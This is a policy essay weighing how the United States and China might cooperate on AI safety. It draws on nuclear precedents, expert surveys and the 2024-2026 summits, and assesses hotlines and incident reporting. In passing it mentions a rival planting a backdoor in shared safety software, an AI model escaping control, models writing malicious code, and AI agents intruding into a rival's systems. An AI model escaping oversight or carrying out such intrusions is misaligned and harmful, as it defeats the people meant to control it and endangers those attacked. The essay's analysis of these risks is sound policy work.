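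Pandemic surveillance is a less encouraging example. Governments have shared flu samples through an international network since 1952, and they must now report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours. But in 2003 officials in Beijing hid SARS patients from international inspectors. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford.

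Most of the laboratory exchanges on nuclear materials began in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia was short of money and the United States paid for much of the work, so the exchanges are weaker evidence of cooperation between rivals than Castro implies. A better Cold War example is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country's scientists measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They shared measurement methods but kept their warhead designs secret. An American programme with Chinese nuclear laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

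In the early 1960s, the United States also gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

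AI is a harder case in several ways. Sweden could detect Chernobyl from more than 1,000 kilometres away, but a failure inside an AI company may leave no trace that other countries can detect. Reactors and warheads are separate machines, so the Americans could help with one without improving the other, whereas the same AI model can write a bank's software or carry out a cyberattack, and a method that makes it more dependable may improve both uses. Governments ran the nuclear laboratories, but much of the expertise on frontier AI is in companies and universities. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap", because the officials who would manage a crisis are not the people who understand the models.

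### Which safety research is least risky to share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers in working with a rival on technical safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then apply these to four areas of research:

| Area | Main dangers | Less risky versions |
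|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used for training | Inspectors may learn about chips and security systems, and a rival may build in a way to fake compliance | Check only facts agreed in advance, and develop the tools in public with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols: written procedures, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
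| Infrastructure: shared computers and software for safety research | A rival may tamper with it or use it to build more capable AI | Share general testing software such as Inspect, from Britain's testing institute |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can improve the rival's models, and tests of hacking skill can reveal secrets | Test for false or biased content, or work on making benchmarks more reliable |

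Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can share verification and protocols more easily than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't want governments to avoid the harder areas altogether. Their model for verification is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much a flight could reveal. Even that treaty later broke down, when the United States left in 2020 and Russia left the following year.

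By this ranking, Castro's proposals vary in difficulty. Shared incident records come under protocols, and agreeing on what counts as an incident would be a sensible start. His definition would need narrowing, because a widely used model that wrote malicious code only once in a million uses could still produce 100 reports a day. Joint red-team exercises come under evaluations and may require privileged access to the models. Castro doesn't discuss verification, perhaps because he proposes no limits for a country to check.

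Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later research. This omission matters because some of the topics that are safest to cooperate on are the least relevant to strategic safety. Rivals can test for biased answers together without revealing much, but Castro considers bias a domestic problem. Tests of whether a model can design a pathogen or attack a power grid are much more relevant to other countries' security, but also much more sensitive.

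Scientists already work together on a large scale. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

### "Seatbelts and brakes"

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more sceptical of technical cooperation. Imbrie and Kania had already worried that safety research could make a rival's military AI more usable, and RAND gives examples of how this happens. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can teach it to respect freedom or to repeat Communist Party ideology. They can also use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would especially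 help Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips.

Sharing what RAND calls "seatbelts and brakes" could also lead to the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. American officials had a similar reason for not giving nuclear locks to Pakistan. They feared that with better control over its weapons, Pakistan would keep them closer to readiness, raising the overall danger.

RAND therefore prefers nontechnical topics, such as how to manage risks, which capabilities should cause alarm, and how to run a safety institute. It thinks the United States could also learn from China on these topics, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force when it wrote required some form of incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues agree with RAND about protocols and incident reports, but are more willing to share technical work on verification.

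RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway, and replies that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. But getting a safety method a few months late is also harmful if a model escapes in the meantime.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests a test for individual techniques. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The rule is useful but leaves out risk compensation, which here means that a rival may use a model more because it is safer. Even if each use becomes a quarter less dangerous, the total danger rises when the rival's use grows by more than a third. The rule works best for measures that don't encourage wider use, such as a better filter for questions about pathogens.

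### Thirteen experts rate twelve topics

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who did the research at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked 13 experts which topics the American and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. ChinaTalk published the results shortly before the September summit between Trump and Xi. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on AI safety in "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries. Each expert rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

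Both groups thought that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about its chances. The former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. On feasibility and value combined, the leading topics were:

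- models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists;
- nuclear risk.

The sample was small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. In a group of seven, a two-point change in one person's score moves the average by almost 0.3. No serving Chinese official took part, so the ratings show what some experts think Beijing would accept. Still, the former officials have seen such talks fail, so their doubts deserve some weight. They also lend support to one of Castro's ideas, because fixing open-source software is close to his proposal for reporting vulnerabilities. Both countries run the same open-source programs, so each gains from the other's repairs.

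### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The official record begins in November 2023, when the two governments recognised the need for formal talks on AI. They met in Geneva the following May, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The American team consisted largely of technical experts, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other side, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their industry, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

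The two sides may have wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement but signed no agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. The statement covers only the decision itself, so AI could still sort the warnings on which a president would base it. That is narrower than Bucknall and colleagues suggest when they write that the leaders agreed to avoid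 integrating AI into nuclear command and control.

The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump returned to office. Interest revived in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to a new dialogue, but the Chinese announcement didn't say what it would cover. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors and that talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Nearly sixteen weeks later, Xiao was still urging both governments to move quickly.

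The September summit in Washington produced more. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a statement from China's State Council both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two texts, which differ slightly: the American one promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese one "in" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese statement, however, calls it AI throughout. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said the two countries would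 also sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should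 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Xi had used the same phrase about AI in general at a conference in July, so it isn't clearly a promise about weapons.

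| Meeting | What the governments put in writing | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries, with no joint statement | Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese team had not engaged with frontier risks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | There will be a dialogue on AI | It will aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
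| Washington, September 2026 | There will be a further exchange by or in November, and a channel for incidents | Trump is reluctant to add guardrails |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | In China's account, AI should always stay under human control | Humans will always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Even if both governments put Bessent's version in writing, it would leave a lot open. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean only that an officer approves targets from a list drawn up by software. Amodei has said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. If that was true at Minab, the promise would not have prevented the strike on the school.

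### Emergency contact points

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. It is a confidence-building measure, meaning it lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. Three weeks before the September summit, Xiao had proposed a modest version in which the relevant agencies in each country would name emergency contacts. The contacts would handle major accidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyberattacks and newly discovered vulnerabilities. This arrangement could later grow into a fuller crisis system.

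Such a channel could make it much easier to tell accidents from attacks. In the earlier example of intrusions by a rival's AI systems, fewer than one in six of the analysts' warnings of an attack were right. If the rival promptly admitted 90% of its accidents and the analysts believed it, about two in three of their warnings would be right. But a rival that expected to be believed could also describe its attacks as accidents. The channel therefore needs either more trust than Castro allows for or evidence that can replace trust. A government could provide some evidence quickly, for example by announcing the minute at which it will stop the agent, so that the victim can check that the intrusion ends then.

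The U.S. government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn Beijing. Under California's law, developers report incidents to the state, but there is no federal equivalent, so Washington may have to rely on companies to tell it. As of mid-November, public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

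A crisis hotline works only if the other side answers. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on such a line, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call, Kimmel writes. China also suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. A channel between technical agencies might be easier to keep open in a crisis than one between defence ministers, though nobody has tested this for AI.

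Rules depend less on a hotline when both sides can observe their effects. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships should behave when they met, including a ban on simulated attacks, and each captain could see whether the other complied. Xiao's suggestions of protected infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities come closest to such rules. They are harder to enforce, because the victim of a hack can see the damage but may not know who caused it.

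### Talks without bargaining

Several proposals try to make cooperation possible by requiring little of either side. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. Meetings would help each country learn from the other and see that its rival isn't ignoring safety altogether. American officials couldn't simply trust a Chinese assurance, but Sheehan thinks they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has worked seriously on a risk.

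MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want American and Chinese government specialists to meet regularly about a short list of risks, namely cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would send senior officials along with the experts to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. They oppose treating the meetings as a negotiation, and would keep export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Others want the two governments to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hopes for agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests defining red lines for matters such as cyber operations and model theft.

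Hass and Chan discuss a middle course in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, also for Brookings. Chan proposes nonbinding safety guidelines for frontier models, so that criminals can't just pick the less restrictive country's model. Chan also proposes a hotline and limited sharing of information about attempted misuse. The two governments could exchange examples of suspicious prompts and categories of attacker without revealing how a model works.

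Parallel action suits measures that benefit the country that takes them, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities. It helps less with a race in which each side would slow down only if the other did, because slowing that race requires a commitment. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough, but it can begin before anyone solves the problem of verification.

### American doubts and Chinese doubts

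Many Americans doubt that China would keep an agreement. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal commercial secrets for its own companies. Kimmel calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Critics also complain about distillation and slow compliance with trade commitments, and suspect that Beijing uses long negotiations to delay change. Kimmel accepts much of this but thinks it is a reason to choose topics carefully, since some risks threaten China as well. An agreement to warn each other about terrorists seeking pathogens is more credible than one that requires China to give up an advantage.

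Chinese experts worry that the United States will use AI safety to hold China back. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who writes that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. She would limit the US-China talks to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. She also wants reciprocity, and says China wouldn't accept risk assessments on terms set by the United States alone.

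Recent events give her some grounds for concern. Xiao notes that Washington has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew its model from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Even when a government has good reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool from foreigners, they may fear that it will use the same reasons to restrict ordinary products.

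Some Chinese experts fear that joint red-team exercises would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese companies, according to Geopolitechs. China would therefore probably reject tests that examine a model's weights and code, but promises would be hard to verify without that access. Chinese observers also doubt that an American commitment would survive Congress or the next president, and the lapse of the Geneva channel supports that doubt.

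Each side also doubts the other's domestic controls. According to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint, Chinese officials have asked whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models. The question is reasonable after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it weakens the common American view that safety talks are a way to improve Chinese behaviour.

Export controls are the hardest issue to keep out of the talks. Sheehan argues that a country that adopts safety measures only in exchange for chips will apply those measures half-heartedly. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, though she doesn't ask for a trade of chips for safety measures. Such restraint would be a small concession for Washington and would remove one excuse for cancelling a meeting.

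### What other countries want

Other countries have no place in the new channel between Washington and Beijing, even though they use American and Chinese models and criminals use those models to attack their hospitals. An alert that passes only between the two capitals doesn't help Japan or Brazil. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) reports that the secretary-general called for a global system of governance at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Cai likewise argues that a few technological powers shouldn't decide the rules without the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

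Beijing has its own reasons to make this argument. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts fear that an exclusive arrangement with Washington, a "G2", would damage China's standing as a representative of developing countries. But poorer countries also have practical interests that the two powers may neglect. Bucknall and colleagues note that a UN advisory body has called for wider access to AI infrastructure. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations to help them repair their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, which left most of the world without access.

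Other countries could also contribute expertise. A safeguard that works in English or Chinese may fail in Swahili or Bengali, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing models in many languages requires people who know those languages and cultures. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, proposes extending the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. Britain and France made a similar pledge with the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the most valuable addition.
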